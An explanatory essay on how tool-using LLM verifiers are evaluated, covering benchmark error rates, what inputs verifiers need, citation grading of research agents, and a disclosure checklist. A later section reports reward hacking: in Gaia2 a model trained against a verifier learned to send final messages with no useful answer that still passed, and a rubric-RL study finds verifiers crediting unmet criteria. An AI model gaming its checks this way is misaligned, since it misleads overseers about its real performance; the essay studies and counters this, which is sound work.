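*Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports one of the lowest error rates for a verifier with tools. The benchmark has 130 research tasks that require browsing the live web, and its verifier checks both the answers and the pages they cite. A person repeated 720 of the verifier's checks, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35. That person and a developer of the verifier then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the person had been wrong in 27. In another, two sources gave different years. The verifier was wrong in the remaining 7, or about 1% of the 720 checks.

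In four of the seven cases, the deciding information was in collapsed sections of web pages, which a visitor can open with a click but the retrieval tool couldn't. The verifier misjudged the evidence only in the other three.

Detailed rubrics made this low rate possible. Each task has its own tree of criteria, with 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest. The leaves are narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of furniture fits the budget or whether the cited page supports a statement. The tree also determines how one failure affects the other criteria. A wardrobe that misses one of its four requirements fails, but the other items can still earn partial credit. If a task asks for a paper and its first author's email address, the program checks the address only when the paper is correct.

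People decided what a good answer requires during at least 1,000 hours of work on the tasks and evaluation scripts, so the verifier never has to. The 1% error rate applies to narrow questions and probably wouldn't hold for a verifier that received only the task and a long answer.

This figure isn't an error rate for whole answers either, because the seven errors could affect as many as seven of the 30 answers. The audit also examined only disagreements, and the developer who reviewed them had an interest in the outcome. If the person's original judgements had been treated as correct, the error rate would have been 4.9%, five times as high.

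### What interaction adds

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same verifiers with and without access to tools. The benchmark contains 516 records of AI agents' work on web research, files and databases, and office documents. For files, databases and documents, the researchers recreated the state the agent had left them in, so the verifier could inspect the result directly.

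They report F1, which can be written as

F1 = 2 · correct passes / (2 · correct passes + false passes + false fails)

Interaction raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain varied by task; GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on databases. Allowing more tool calls also helped, though most of the benefit came from the first few.

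Shi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with tools beats the strongest models without them. That is true of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5-mini, which scored lower with tools than Gemini 3 Pro did without them (75.1).

F1 also doesn't show how a verifier's errors divide between false passes and false fails. If half the records show successful work, a verifier that accepts everything gets an F1 of 66.7, higher than GPT-5-mini's score without tools. A table of both error types would make such a verifier obvious.

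More information didn't always help. On Word documents, GPT-5-mini scored 76.9 with screenshots, 72.2 with a text description of the screen, and 54.5 with both. The test has only 24 Word records, so the exact figures are unreliable. On spreadsheets, using both screenshots and text worked best.

### What a verifier has to be shown

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) tested three verifier models on 1,100 human-labelled claims, changing only the material each model received. The most expensive model costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. Supplying the document affected accuracy far more than paying for a better model did.

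The verifier's balanced accuracy also affects how precisely a score can be corrected, because the correction formula divides by twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Without the document, this divisor is only 0.13 to 0.17, so the correction multiplies any error in the reported rate by about six to eight. With the document, the divisor is 0.55 to 0.59, and the error less than doubles.

A reference answer isn't always a good substitute for the source. When Kumar and colleagues gave a verifier a news article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in summaries of that article. When they added a good summary written by a person, the figure rose to 70%, apparently because the verifier treated true sentences as unsupported if the human summary didn't mention them. For questions with one correct answer, a reference answer helped, and it worked better than the source text.

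When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, the verifier found 98% as many errors as with the full source but made slightly more false accusations. It made 12.4 false accusations per correct answer with no document, 7.5 with the true source, and 20.9 with a wrong document of the same length.

Poor verdicts can also worsen the responses they are meant to improve. In one experiment, models revised their responses using reports from a verifier that couldn't see the original instructions. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%, and giving them an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. A deployed verifier usually sees at least the user's request, but hiding only the specific requirements from the verifier lowered the share nearly as much.

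### Grading the citations of research agents

Research agents search the web and write reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) graded such reports from 14 models. A program pairs each sentence with the page it cites. The evaluation then checks whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the sentences passed the fact check.

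The tools that produce these scores can make mistakes. The relevance check reads only the first 5,000 characters of a page. The fact check fails a sentence if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain, so a good citation can fail because the page loaded incompletely. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the agent meant it only for the last one.

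Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the verifier's judgements by hand to adjust it, but they don't report its false pass and false fail rates, which are needed to correct the scores. The scores can still give an upper limit on how many of GPT-5.4's citations are supported. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the fact check 76.8% of the time, so the verifier must accept at least that share of Claude's supported sentences. GPT-5.4 passed 47.7% of the time. If the verifier also accepts at least 76.8% of GPT-5.4's supported sentences, then at most about 62% of its citations are supported, so at least about 38% lack support.

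The fact-check score fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the verifier's error rates stayed constant, the true drop was at least this large, because constant error rates shrink the differences between scores. But the error rates may have changed. If agents that search more also write longer passages before each citation, the program will attach more sentences to pages not meant to support them. Checking a sample by hand at each limit would separate this effect from a real decline.

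### After a model trains against the verifier

A verifier's false pass rate is an average over the wrong answers it was tested on. Training a model against the verifier changes which wrong answers the model produces, so the false pass rate can change even though the verifier stays the same.

Suppose 96% of a model's wrong answers are ordinary ones that the verifier accepts 1% of the time, and the other 4% are unusual ones that it accepts 90% of the time. The overall false pass rate is about 4.6%, the same as AtomCite's with page images. Training rewards the unusual kind whenever it appears. If that kind grows to half of all wrong answers, the false pass rate rises to 45.5%. With a sensitivity of 90.4%, a model that is right only half the time would then get a reported score of 68%. Correcting that score with the old error rates would raise it to 74%, even further from the true 50%.

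*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps. During its development, the team trained a model with their verifier as the reward. On search tasks, the model learned to send final messages that contained no useful answer but still passed an early version of the verifier. Most tasks involve several actions that ordinary code can compare with a reference solution, but a search task depends on one written message, which a language model judges. The team added a general check on the message's style, and the exploit stopped working in later experiments.

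In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the Gaia2 verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model given all the criteria in one prompt. Such a test is useful for choosing a verifier, but it can't show what a model would learn to exploit during training, because the attempts came from running existing models on the benchmark. Froger and colleagues also altered correct solutions to check whether the verifier would reject them, and they point out that these tests catch only the behaviour that developers anticipate.

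A more accurate verifier reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate reference panel graded models during training. Before training, the stronger of the two training verifiers, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel 92% of the time. During training, the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that this verifier newly marked as met.

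The reference panel also illustrates the remedy, which is to score the trained model with verifiers that were not used in its training. These should differ in their tools as well as their language models, because two verifiers that read the same faulty OCR text can make the same mistake, and a model that has learned to exploit it would fool both. They also have to stay separate from development, because if a developer repeatedly picks the version of a model that scores best with them, their errors begin to affect the result too. Mind2Web 2 keeps the evaluation scripts for 120 of its 130 tasks private, partly to prevent their use as a training reward.

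*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds three ways of testing them. Researchers compare a verifier's verdicts with human labels, measure how well a robot performs after training with the verifier, or search for behaviour that it scores wrongly. The last two can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of labelled examples misses. For a trained model, researchers also need a new sample of human labels to estimate the verifier's current error rates.

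### What an evaluation report should disclose about its tools

- The language model that gives the verdicts, its version and settings, and the full prompt.
- Each query tool and its version, the collection or search engine it uses, the date of the search and any excluded websites.
- The form in which pages reach the verifier: embedded text, OCR text or images, with the OCR system, the image resolution and any length limit.
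- Content that the tools can't open, such as collapsed sections, pages behind a login or scanned attachments.
- The limits on tool calls and on the size of the evidence packet, and how often the verifier reached them.
- The number of failed searches and pages that didn't load, and whether these counted as rejections, abstentions or exclusions.
- The rules for splitting an answer into claims and matching each claim to a citation, and who wrote the criteria.
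- False passes, false fails and abstentions as counts, measured with the same tools and separately for each system under comparison.
- Results for the same claims without the tools, and with at least one alternative such as page images in place of OCR text.
- The number of verdicts that changed between identical runs.
- Who labelled the claims, whether they saw the verifier's verdicts, and how many undisputed labels they checked.
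- Both the raw and the corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the error rates.
- Whether any graded system trained against this verifier or one with the same tools, and its score from a verifier it had never met.
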